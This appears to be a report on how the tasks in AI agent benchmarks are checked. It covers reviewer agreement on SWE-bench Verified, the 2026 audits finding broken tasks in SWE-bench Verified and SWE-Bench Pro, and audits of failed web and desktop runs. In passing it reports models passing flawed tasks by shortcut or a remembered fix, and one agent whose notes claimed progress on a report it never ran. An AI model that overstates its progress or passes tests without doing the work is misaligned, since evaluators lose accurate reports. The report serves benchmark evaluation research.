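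OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 much longer desktop tasks, has strong human evidence of feasibility, but its human times are only estimates. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), two people independently completed each task from start to finish and checked whether it was solvable from the instruction and environment. The builders removed tasks that remained infeasible or ambiguous. The reported median human time of about 1.6 hours comes from ranges that two annotators chose, such as "10–30 min" or "2–5 hours". The builders replaced each range with its midpoint and took the geometric mean when the two annotators' choices differed. A choice of "2–5 hours" therefore counted as 210 minutes, even if the work took only two hours.

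The builders say that the tasks take about 48 times as long as those in the first OSWorld. This factor is rough because it compares estimates for skilled users with measured times for students new to the software, but the difference is far too large to be an artefact of the method.

The two annotators showed that people can finish the 17 longest tasks, but their success does not establish that agents can do so within the builders' limit of 500 steps per task. No model in the builders' analysis by task length fully completed any of those tasks. In one published run, an agent took 493 steps to file an expense claim and earned 0.76 of the marks. Agents that could combine several actions into one step needed fewer steps, so the same limit may be tighter for some agents than for others.

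Cost helps explain why estimates are so common. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests agents on producing documents from web research, has no controlled human baseline. It estimates that having one person attempt each of 110 tasks would take three hours per task and cost $4,950 at $15 an hour. Three people per task would cost nearly $15,000, before any platform fees. The paper instead takes human times from the editing history of each reference document. These are real working times, but they were recorded only about every three minutes, and the person who made each document may already have known what it should look like when finished.

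*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* combines measured and estimated times for the same reason. Its annotators used stopwatches for most tasks, but the researchers used published estimates for the hardest programming problems because new timings would have cost too much. As in METR's suite, the most demanding tasks had the least measured evidence.

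## How do expert reviewers judge a task, and how reliable are they?

Reviewing a task takes much less work than attempting it. A reviewer who compares the instruction, the reference solution and the tests can spot the mismatch in scikit-learn-14520, where the tests required wording that the issue never gave. OpenAI relied on such reviewers to build SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and published their ratings, so other researchers could check how much the reviewers agreed and what they missed.

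### How OpenAI ran the review

OpenAI had 93 software developers experienced in Python review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench. Prospective reviewers had to pass onboarding tests, which OpenAI's engineers built from 50 tasks they had labelled with particular care. Reviewers did not have to know the projects beforehand, but they had time to study each codebase. Three reviewers rated each task separately, for a total of 5,097 reviews. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automating this work, estimates that the reviews took about 2,265 hours, or 27 minutes each.

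OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* lists the questions reviewers answer. Reviewers open the original pull request, then read the issue while imagining an experienced engineer who has the code but cannot ask for clarification. They must not follow external links or read the discussion below the issue, because the agent gets neither. They then study the reference solution and the tests, and judge whether the tests would reject a reasonable fix. They rate the issue and the tests separately from 0 to 3 and explain each rating in at least 100 characters.

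| Rating | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear what a successful fix requires | Cover all possible solutions |
| 1 | Some gaps, but one sensible interpretation | Accept most correct solutions but may reject unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, so it is unclear what success would look like | May reject perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow, too broad or aimed at something else |

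Reviewers also estimated how long the fix would take, reported any other major problem and rated their own confidence. OpenAI treated a rating of 2 or 3 as severe and used only the worst of the three reviewers' ratings. A single reviewer could therefore remove a task by giving either part a severe rating or by reporting another major problem.

Under this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had underspecified issue text and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. These figures add up to 99.4%, but OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks in all, so at least 31% must have had both faults. This overlap is unsurprising, because a test that checks a detail missing from the issue gives reviewers reason to fault both the issue and the test.

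About 540 tasks remained. OpenAI chose 500 of them, keeping as many as possible of those that would take more than an hour and picking the rest at random.

### What the worst-rating rule gains and costs

A hypothetical example shows why OpenAI might let one reviewer overrule two others. Here, a task is flawed if its text or tests are unfair to the agent, and sound otherwise. Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags 15% of sound tasks and correctly flags 60% of flawed ones, and the three reviewers' errors are independent.

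Under the worst-rating rule, a sound task is kept only if all three reviewers clear it, which has a probability of 0.85³, or 61.4%, so the rule removes 38.6% of sound tasks. All three miss a flawed task with a probability of 0.4³, or 6.4%, so the rule removes 93.6% of flawed tasks. A majority rule, which requires at least two flags to remove a task, removes 6.1% of sound tasks but only 64.8% of flawed ones. The table applies several rules to 1,000 tasks, 300 of them flawed.

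| Rule for removing a task | Sound tasks removed | Flawed tasks removed | Tasks kept | Flawed share of kept tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer flags it | 15% | 60% | 715 | 16.8% |
| Any of three flags it | 38.6% | 93.6% | 449 | 4.3% |
| At least two of three flag it | 6.1% | 64.8% | 763 | 13.8% |
| All three flag it | 0.3% | 21.6% | 933 | 25.2% |

The worst-rating rule leaves the cleanest set, but 270 of the 551 tasks it removes are sound. OpenAI accepted this loss and called its own filter "likely to be overzealous". It had enough spare tasks to lose some good ones. The same loss would matter more for a benchmark of 100 expensive tasks.

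*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) uses the opposite rule to make each flag trustworthy. Two language models judged whether the tests in coding benchmarks demand more than the issue asks for, and a task counted as overspecified only if both flagged it. OpenAI's model alone wrongly flagged 18% of tasks known to be fine, and requiring both models to agree reduced this to 4%.

Reviewers can also discuss a task instead of voting. *Multi-SWE-bench* hired 68 annotators and assigned two to each task, who labelled it separately, then reviewed each other's work and settled on one label. Discussion can correct one reviewer's careless mistake, but a more confident colleague may also talk a reviewer out of a justified objection. The project's team prepared reference answers and required at least 80% accuracy for each programming language, which permits up to one wrong label in five.

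### How often the reviewers agreed

Few of OpenAI's flags were unanimous. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), which introduces an automatic reviewing tool, counts the tasks on which all three reviewers agreed. The approximate figures below add back the tasks that the paper's researchers later removed, and they match OpenAI's percentages.

| | All three cleared it | Reviewers split | All three flagged it |
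|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text | 1,049 (62%) | 589 (35%) | 61 (4%) |
| Tests | 660 (39%) | 718 (42%) | 321 (19%) |

All three reviewers flagged fewer than one in ten of the 650 tasks flagged for their text, compared with about three in ten of those flagged for their tests. So for most removals on either ground, at least one reviewer who had read the same material disagreed.

Oliva and colleagues measured agreement between reviewers with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They report 0.41 for the tests. For the issue text, they report 0.24 in one part of the paper and 0.21 in another. Researchers often treat values below about 0.67 as too low to rely on. The score for the issue text is low partly because most ratings were mild, so two reviewers of the same issue would have agreed about 70% of the time by chance, compared with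 the 77% or so that they did.

These scores also allow a rough estimate of how many tasks a majority rule would have flagged. Chance agreement depends on how many individual reviews contained a flag, and that number, together with the unanimous counts, determines how many of the split tasks had two flags. By this estimate, a majority rule would have flagged 11% to 15% of the tasks for their text, instead of 38.3%, and 35% to 41% for their tests, instead of 61.1%. OpenAI's 2024 estimate of how many tasks had problems therefore depended heavily on how it combined the ratings.

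Oliva and colleagues ran a similar review. Seven software engineering researchers, all with at least three years of professional experience, rated 840 tasks from another dataset on OpenAI's scales, with two people per task. They practiced together for a week and then worked for seven weeks, but weekly agreement never reached 0.67. It was lowest for the tests of SQLGlot, a project the reviewers did not know well, and higher in a week dominated by a project they had already discussed in depth. They conclude that reviews on this scale need people who contribute to each project. They also write that OpenAI used a moderator to settle disagreements, but OpenAI's account describes only the worst-rating rule.

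Even experts who know a project can disagree with its past decisions. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed proposed fixes without knowing who had written them. They accepted only about 68% of the 47 human-written fixes that the projects had actually merged. They rated about 85% of these fixes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement was about finishing touches. Deciding whether to merge a fix involves more taste, though, than deciding whether a test is fair.

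### Mistakes that all three reviewers share

The worked example assumed that reviewers make errors independently. That assumption is the most likely to fail, because all three reviewers read the same documents with the same instructions. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* provides evidence of shared mistakes. Two of its researchers reread the tasks on which OpenAI's reviewers had agreed, looking for two patterns that break OpenAI's own criteria. They removed 148 tasks whose tests all three reviewers had accepted (22% of such tasks), mostly because a test required an exact error message that the issue never gave. They also removed 34 tasks whose text all three had accepted, mostly because key information was behind an external link.

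The tests for Multi-SWE-bench, which covers seven other programming languages and had different annotators, had the same problem. The researchers removed 384 tasks, or about 23% of those whose tests both annotators had accepted. This suggests that reviewers in general readily accept an exact message as a normal thing for a test to check.

Some of these corrections are debatable. One Django test expects a particular line reporting an invalid integer, which the issue does not quote, but Python's standard argument parser generates that line, so an ordinary fix would probably produce it. The matplotlib-25859 issue asks what the parameters "False, 1" are and shows the relevant code only in a linked image. OpenAI had at some point told reviewers to assume that embedded images would be visible, so those who cleared the task may have been following instructions. Extra reviewers with the same instructions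 would probably have cleared it too, even though an agent that receives only text cannot see the code.

A change to the worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose that nobody can see the flaw in 60 of the 300 flawed tasks by reading them, and that a reviewer catches each of the other 240 with probability 0.75. The average catch rate is still 60%, but the worst-rating rule now leaves about 64 flawed tasks instead of 19, and the flawed share of the kept tasks rises from 4.3% to 12.9%. Doubling the number of reviewers to six would raise that share to 18.5%, because the extra reviewers would remove more sound tasks and none of those 60.

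### Did the filter remove impossible tasks or hard ones?

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified using Agentless, an open-source program for running models on coding tasks. OpenAI took this as support for its suspicion that faulty tasks had made agents look worse than they were. But removing hard tasks would also raise the score, and the reviewers estimated that 22.2% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer an hour or more, compared with 9% of those in SWE-bench Verified.

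This happened even though OpenAI tried to keep long tasks. Only about 12% of the long tasks passed the review, compared with 37% of the shorter ones, assuming OpenAI kept every long task that passed. Long tasks may be flawed more often, since a larger fix gives the tests more arbitrary details to check. Reviewers may also have been quicker to flag tasks they found hard to understand. In *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, reference solutions averaged 78 changed lines for the Python tasks whose tests all the reviewers rejected and 14 for those whose tests all the reviewers accepted, which fits both explanations.

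The smaller share of long tasks cannot explain much of the higher score. If GPT-4o had failed every long task, it would have needed to solve 20.6% of the shorter ones to score 16% overall. At that rate, the new mix of tasks would have raised its score only to 18.7%. Most of the 17-point rise would remain unexplained, although the shorter tasks may also have become easier on average.

OpenAI therefore compared scores within bands of estimated difficulty, averaged over several agent programs. Scores rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which had the most tasks. A change in the mix of difficulties alone would have left the score within each band the same, so this is good evidence that the filter did more than remove long tasks. It does not show that the removed tasks were impossible, because each band is wide and the reviewers may have removed the harder tasks within it. A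 vague issue also lowers an agent's score, even when a capable engineer could still resolve it.

GPT-4o's overall scores show that some of the rejected tasks could be solved. It scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the 31.7% of tasks that passed the review. The tasks that passed contributed about 0.317 × 33.2, or 10.5 points, to the original score. The other 5.5 points must have come from rejected tasks, so GPT-4o solved about 8% of those. If it never passed a flawed task and found the rejected sound tasks as easy as the kept ones, about a quarter of the rejected tasks were sound and the rest were flawed. This is a rough estimate, which would be too high if GPT-4o passed some underspecified tasks by luck and too low if the rejected sound tasks were harder than average.

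### How many flawed tasks remained

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a report for Epoch AI, estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks kept in the benchmark are incorrect, ambiguous or impossible. Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the public leaderboard had solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave about 30 invalid tasks, or 6% of the benchmark. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved gave 10%.

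Because the sample had only 40 tasks, the 95% interval around 35% runs from about 22% to 50%. That sampling error alone would put the unsolved invalid tasks anywhere from 4% to 9% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain also applied strict criteria to get an upper bound. For example, they counted one task as invalid because its issue mentions negative hours while its tests also cover negative minutes, which many engineers would handle without being told.

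Their method could also miss invalid tasks. They assume that a task solved by three or more submissions is sound, but an agent can pass an underspecified task by guessing well or remembering the published fix. Their 10% figure also includes tasks that one or two agents had solved, so it is not the share of infeasible tasks. Those successes suggest that the tasks were feasible, if perhaps unfair.

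Later estimates are higher. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports flaws in 59.4% of the 138 hard tasks it rechecked. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI now marks the benchmark as "Flawed" and calls the 5% to 10% figure a previous estimate.

Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 117 (23%) of the 500 tasks, all of which human reviewers had cleared. The models largely agreed with the reviewers on clear rejections, flagging 65 of 67 other tasks whose tests all three reviewers had rejected. But the models had to apply a stricter standard, flagging any test that would reject even one reasonable fix, while OpenAI's reviewers could accept a test that might reject unusual solutions. The models rated 39 of the 500 tasks (about 8%) as severe, which is close to Brand and Denain's range.

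Aggarwal and Hu also tested the flags by running code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the doubtful requirements in the flagged tasks' tests, but it was also one of the two judges, so this check was not fully independent of the flags. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only those tests, and 61% passed. This is an upper limit on the share of wrongly rejected fixes, since a looser test can also let a wrong fix through. When they forced the same loosening on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

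METR found a much smaller problem. Maintainers in its study reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid fix for only one issue. With so few issues, the true share with a valid fix among the failed patches could be as high as 18%. The maintainers also required good code, so they may have rejected some patches that fixed the issue.

The studies also used different agents, which may be the most important difference. METR's agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and still failed many sound tasks. The 30 best submissions in Aggarwal and Hu's study solved 88% of the unflagged tasks but only 31% of the flagged ones, so most of their remaining failures were on tasks with doubtful tests. As agents improve, a fixed number of flawed tasks makes up a growing share of their failures.

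### What reviewers miss when they do not attempt the task

The SWE-bench developers write on the benchmark's website that reviewers checked that tasks are solvable given the available information. The reviewers read the tasks but were not asked to attempt them. They had to decide whether the tests would accept every reasonable solution, which meant thinking of solutions other than the one they were given.

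It is hard to tell by reading alone whether a task's tests would reject a reasonable solution. In the task django-16667, a date widget crashes when a user submits a very large year, month or day, and the issue's only requirement is that it not crash. The test passes only if the widget returns the exact string "0-0-0". An engineer could also prevent the crash by returning what the user typed, which is how the widget treats other invalid dates, but that fix fails the test. Someone who attempted the repair before seeing the tests might well write that fix and discover that the test rejects it. A reviewer who has just read a reference solution that returns "0-0-0" has less reason to think of the alternative.

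Aggarwal and Hu looked for this effect in their model judges. Showing them the reference solution changed 5 of 138 verdicts, about as many as changed when they ran the same judges again. The model judges may be less easily influenced than people, or the effect may be too small to detect in 138 tasks. These studies include no comparable experiment on OpenAI's human reviewers.

Reviewers also cannot tell whether the benchmark's software works by reading a task. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that SWE-bench's program for reading test results misread many of them. In django-15278 it failed to read 55 tests correctly, sometimes because it treated a sentence describing a test as the test's name. Correcting the program changed the recorded test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches that had passed. A reviewer who compared the issue with the test code would not have noticed these errors,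 or the problems with the 16 tasks that Epoch AI cannot run reliably.

The reviewers' instructions contain no question about the environment, the agent's tools or its budget, only a general one about other major problems. OpenAI dealt with the environment separately by moving the benchmark into containers. The estimated repair times don't establish whether the agent's budget is sufficient, because they assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the codebase and has had the issue clarified if it was too vague. Brand and Denain cite a small test by METR in which engineers repaired four tasks that reviewers had rated as taking less than 15 minutes. The repairs took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so three of the four exceeded the estimate. Four tasks are too few to prove much, and nobody reported how well the engineers knew the code.

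## What do audits of published benchmarks find?

Once a benchmark is public, auditors can study thousands of recorded agent attempts that its builders didn't have. A failed attempt can contain a reasonable solution that the tests reject, which a reviewer would otherwise have to imagine. Auditors therefore usually start with the tasks or runs that agents failed. This finds impossible tasks efficiently, but it makes the resulting percentages easy to misread.

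### The tasks that o3 did not solve reliably

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks its reviewers had cleared in 2024. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that o3, one of its 2025 models, did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. OpenAI does not say what success rate counted as consistent, so o3 may have solved some of the 138 occasionally.

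At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and if any of them reported a fault, another team checked it. That check matters because six reviewers can raise many false alarms. If each wrongly flags 15% of sound tasks, as in the worked example for the 2024 review, and their errors are independent, 62% of sound tasks would get at least one flag (1 − 0.85⁶). OpenAI does not report how many flags the checking team rejected.

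OpenAI concluded that about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description. The tests were too strict in about 49 tasks and checked for work the description never mentioned in 26, while 7 tasks had other faults.

The task pylint-4551 has tests that are too strict. Pylint, a program that checks Python code, includes a tool called Pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that Pyreverse ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds, and asked to see something like `a : String` in the diagram. The developer who made the change put part of it in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the project's tests import that function by name. If an agent makes the diagrams show type hints but gives its function another name, the test file cannot load and none of its tests run, including any for features the agent left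 intact. The SWE-bench developers had a filter for missing names meant to catch such cases, but neither the filter nor OpenAI's reviewers caught this one.

The tests for sympy-18199 require work that the issue does not mention. SymPy is a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *a* is a multiple of *p*, then *x* = 0 is a solution, because both remainders are zero. According to the issue, the function misses this solution, for example when *a* is 17 × 17, *n* is 5 and *p* is 17.

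The fix for the missing zero is small, but the pull request resolved three issues, and its summary lists support for composite moduli (non-prime values of *p*). The agent sees only the issue about the missing zero, while the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Both tasks, like scikit-learn-14520, are underspecified but not strictly infeasible. OpenAI describes the 82 tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible" without separating the two groups.

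### Why 59.4% does not describe the whole benchmark

OpenAI audited only 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because o3 had trouble with them, so the 59.4% figure applies only to a group in which faulty tasks were likely to be concentrated. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* instead reports that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed, which would be 297 tasks. If that were true, the best model, which had failed only about 96 tasks, would have had to pass about 200 tasks whose tests reject correct solutions.

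If the 82 judgements are right, at least 16.4% of the 500 tasks are flawed. The true share is probably higher, since the unaudited tasks may have faults too. Their tests are less likely to reject correct solutions, because o3 passed them consistently, unless it had memorised the solutions. But some of these tests could easily be too lenient, since an agent can pass lenient tests without doing all the work.

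For strictly infeasible tasks, 16.4% is closer to a maximum. Many of the 82 flawed tasks are merely underspecified, and the 138 tasks should include nearly all the infeasible ones, because a model could consistently pass an infeasible task only from memory or through a faulty test. The true share could be higher mainly if the engineers missed infeasible tasks among the 56 they cleared.

This estimate is well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain gave for Epoch AI. They started with 85 tasks, while OpenAI started with 138. Applying their 35% rate of invalid tasks to OpenAI's group would give about 48 flawed tasks, or 9.7% of the benchmark. The larger starting group therefore explains some of the difference, and the rest comes from OpenAI's engineers finding fault more often. They may have caught more real flaws, applied a stricter standard, or both.

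If no agent could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score was already within three points of that, leaving little room to measure progress. But some models can pass flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

### The replacement has faults too

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks from Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark was designed to fix four weaknesses of earlier ones, including that models had probably seen the code during training and that builders often removed ambiguous or underspecified issues.

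In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter checked each task's instruction, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks (39%) as possibly broken. OpenAI then had them reviewed in two ways.

In one review, investigator agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, examined each task several times. They could read the project's code, run its tests and study how models had failed. This helped them distinguish missing information from ordinary ambiguity, which an agent can often resolve by reading nearby code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) broken.

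In the other review, five trained software engineers examined each flagged task. They formed their own opinion from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis or the models' attempts. They then assigned a label and a severity rating, and sent disagreements for further review. The engineers judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI combined the two results to estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken.

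The faults fell into four categories, which affect an honest agent differently.

| Category | What is wrong | Can an honest agent pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require implementation details that the instruction omits | Only by guessing the details |
| Underspecified instruction | The tests require behaviour that the instruction omits | Only by doing unrequested work |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of what the instruction requests | Yes, even with an incomplete solution |
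| Misleading instruction | The instruction contradicts the tests or points towards the wrong behaviour | Not by following a contradictory instruction |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading instruction in a task from the OpenLibrary project. The task description called for one space, but the hidden test expected two. The task is infeasible under the five-part definition because no solution can both follow the instruction and pass the test, though an agent that misread the instruction could pass.

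### What the investigator agents missed

The two reviews differed mainly over tests that check too little. This was the category the engineers chose most often for about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), compared with about 30 tasks (4.1%) in the agent review. If every broken task has one main category, faults that make honest work fail account for 180 of the tasks the engineers judged broken and 170 of those the agents did.

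Low-coverage tests may be harder for the agents to notice because they leave no failures to investigate. To find one, an auditor has to think of an incomplete solution and ask whether the tests would catch it. OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the engineers often selected several labels for a task, while the agents tended to record one. An agent that had already found a strict test might not have reported that another test was weak. The count could also be lower because the researcher who made the final decisions in the agent review was cautious.

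The engineers' higher total may be too high. They based their first opinion on the instruction, the tests and the reference solution, whereas the agents could also check the surrounding code. An engineer might therefore have called a detail missing when the project's conventions settled it. The engineers also reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, and OpenAI does not mention mixing in any others as a control. Reviewers who know that every task is under suspicion may be more likely to find fault.

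The agents' and engineers' reviews also agreed less than some summaries suggest. OpenAI reports a 74% overlap between the fault categories that the agents chose and those that the engineers chose. The engineers could choose several categories, which made some overlap easy to get. The Decoder reported that the two sides agreed in 74% of cases on whether a task was broken, but the figure measures whether they found the same kind of fault.

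OpenAI does not directly publish that second kind of agreement, but both reviews must have found at least 163 of the 286 flagged tasks broken (200 + 249 − 286). OpenAI adds that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. "Flagged" here may mean only the 200 tasks that the agents identified, which best fits the fact that the engineers did not count 37 tasks as broken. If so, the engineers confirmed all 200 and added 49.

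The best models must have passed some of the broken tasks. A model scoring 80.3% fails only about 144 of the 731 tasks, fewer than either review judged broken. Even if that model passed every low-coverage task, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with other faults by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'. It may have passed them by guessing, remembering the published fix or taking a shortcut.

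### The 445 tasks that nobody reviewed

In OpenAI's two reviews, the agents judged 70% of the filter's flags justified and the engineers judged 87% justified. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the reviews do not show how many broken tasks it missed. Even a modest miss rate would change the total considerably.

| Broken share of the 445 unflagged tasks | Additional broken tasks | Total, using the agents' count | Total, using the engineers' count |
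|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| 5% | 22 | 30.4% | 37.1% |
| 10% | 45 | 33.4% | 40.2% |
| 20% | 89 | 39.5% | 46.2% |

The filter relied on models' failed attempts, so it probably missed many tasks with lenient tests. An agent can pass such a task with an incomplete fix, and nothing in the record looks wrong.

An independent auditor who checked 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks found that lenient tests were among the most common faults. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, requires that users can register with an invitation token and no email address, but both of its tests still supply an email address. The auditor also found a test that requires a wrong answer. It comes from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, and expects the statement "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" to be false. Flipt's developers later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark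 had copied the earlier version. One person did the audit with help from Anthropic's Claude, so it is weaker evidence than a review by several engineers, but its random sample includes the kinds of task that a search through failures tends to miss.

OpenAI could have estimated its filter's miss rate from a small sample. If engineers had reviewed 60 randomly chosen unflagged tasks and found them all sound, OpenAI could have been 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the 445 unflagged tasks, or about 22, were broken. With five engineers per task, that would have taken 300 reviews, compared with 1,430 for the flagged tasks.

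### Checking the auditors

OpenAI published the results of both 2026 audits without the labels for individual tasks, so outsiders cannot check its judgements, recalculate a model's score without the 82 tasks, or look for mistakes that the engineers shared. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes what reviewers removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, how the builders checked for leaked solutions, and a separate score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. The ratings from the 2024 review show the value of this, since other researchers used them to find mistakes that its reviewers shared.

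Scale AI had made some corrections before the July audit. In a note dated 9 February on the *SWE-Bench Pro* code page, it announced the removal of unit tests that were outdated or had never been meant for inclusion. Some had required the year to be 2025, so they could pass when the builders checked them and then fail every agent from 1 January 2026, whatever code the agent wrote. The Decoder's article on the July audit contains no response from Scale AI.

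### Failed runs on websites and desktops

Coding tasks come with tests written by a project's own developers, but builders of website and desktop tasks usually write the checker themselves, and it may look for one exact answer or final state. Dong and colleagues audited 150 recorded failures from five website and desktop benchmarks and found that 15.3% were wrong. They drew public runs at random within each benchmark, spread across agents, and kept only runs with a complete record of screenshots and actions. In 10.7% of the failures (95% interval 6.7% to 16.6%), the agent had done the work and the checker rejected it. Another 4.7% (2.3% to 9.3%) came from broken tasks.

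| Benchmark | What the checker inspects | Failed runs audited | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% (10% to 29%) |
| WebArena | Answer text, address and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% (10% to 42%) |
| VisualWebArena | As WebArena, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% (5% to 32%) |
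| WorkArena | Particular ServiceNow records and fields | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% (0% to 14%) |
| AssistantBench | Answer text, compared with a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% (10% to 42%) |

The intervals in the last column, calculated with the same method as the overall ones, are too wide to rank the benchmarks reliably. The kinds of error are more informative. WebArena's answer matching rejected five acceptable answers, and OSWorld's checkers missed other valid ways of reaching the goal. The AssistantBench sample had no wrongly rejected answers, but obstacles on the live web caused all five of its broken runs.

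OSWorld's battery task is broken more permanently, because Linux lists batteries and power adapters in the folder `/sys/class/power_supply`, which is empty on OSWorld's virtual machine. Running the agent again would not help.

Dong and colleagues name only this one impossible OSWorld task, so both of the benchmark's broken runs probably came from it. Their percentages count runs, and several agents can fail the same broken task, so a share of 4.7% of failed runs doesn't mean that 4.7% of tasks are broken.

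### How much depends on who judges the runs

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet separately judged all 150 runs. Two groups of people then reviewed the 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure, and 30 on which they had agreed. On these 104 runs, GPT-5.5 and one group of people each found wrong verdicts in 13.5%, while Claude found 7.7% and the other group found 20.2%. An audit by a single judge could therefore have reported a rate more than twice as high as another judge's, though this set was unusually difficult because it included every run on which the models disagreed.

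The two models agreed with each other more often than with people. They gave different verdicts on 11 of the 150 runs, all among the 104 that people reviewed, so they agreed on about 89% of that set. Agreement between a model and a group of people was 76% to 82%, and agreement between the two groups of people was 86%. For the 46 runs that no person reviewed, the final label is the models' shared verdict, so some of those labels could be wrong if both models tend to miss the same faults.

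The auditors also found fewer mistakes without full records. When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 cases of wrongly rejected work instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. Auditors are therefore much less likely to find mistakes in a benchmark that publishes only final answers and scores.

### WebArena Lite

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed the failures on a complete benchmark instead of a small sample. They ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks in WebArena Lite, which are taken from WebArena, in four settings. The agent could take up to 15 or 25 actions, and it kept a structured memory of its progress, either alone or with written guidance about useful routes through the sites.

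Reviewers then examined every run the checker had marked as failed. They changed a failure to a success only if the recorded evidence showed that the agent had done the task and the checker had rejected it for a reason such as strict formatting. They gave the most weight to the state of the website, followed by screenshots and the results of the agent's actions. The agent's own notes could never overrule the other evidence. In one run, the agent entered the dates for a February sales report but never ran the report. The agent claimed substantial progress in its notes, but the reviewers left the run as a failure.

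| Setting | Successes according to the checker | Successes after review | Recovered | Recovered share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions, memory | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 9 | 7.8% |
| 15 actions, memory and guidance | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 12 | 10.3% |
| 25 actions, memory | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 14 | 11.5% |
| 25 actions, memory and guidance | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 12 | 10.5% |

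The reviewers found that 47 of the 468 recorded failures were actually successes, which raises the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, depending on the setting. That 10% share is close to the 10.7% in the audit of five benchmarks. It is about half the 21.7% that Dong and colleagues found for WebArena itself, but their figure came from only 23 runs. This audit and the five-benchmark audit used different agents and reviewers, so their similar overall rates are reassuring, though both groups looked for the same kind of error.

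The checker's mistakes also changed comparisons between settings, so such mistakes do not necessarily cancel out when a researcher compares two agents. Without guidance, the agent had six fewer successes with 25 actions than with 15 according to the checker, but after review the difference was one task. At 15 actions, guidance made no difference in the checker's scores but added three successes in the corrected scores. These differences are small and come from one run per task, and the improvements from guidance were not statistically significant even after correction.

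Some recovered successes are debatable, including runs in which the agent reached a valid result but then used a final action that the system could not accept. The agent arguably failed part of the task by not delivering its answer in the required form, but it did show that the requested information was available.

Gan and colleagues sorted the 102 remaining failures in the best setting by the agent's first serious error, using 16 categories such as endless scrolling or answering too early. They did not look for impossible tasks and had no category for them. In 13 of the failures, the agent used up its 25 actions while still exploring, which would happen if 25 actions were too few for any agent. They also report signs that one task started from a website state left over from the previous run, which could make a task impossible or already complete.

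### What auditing only failures leaves out

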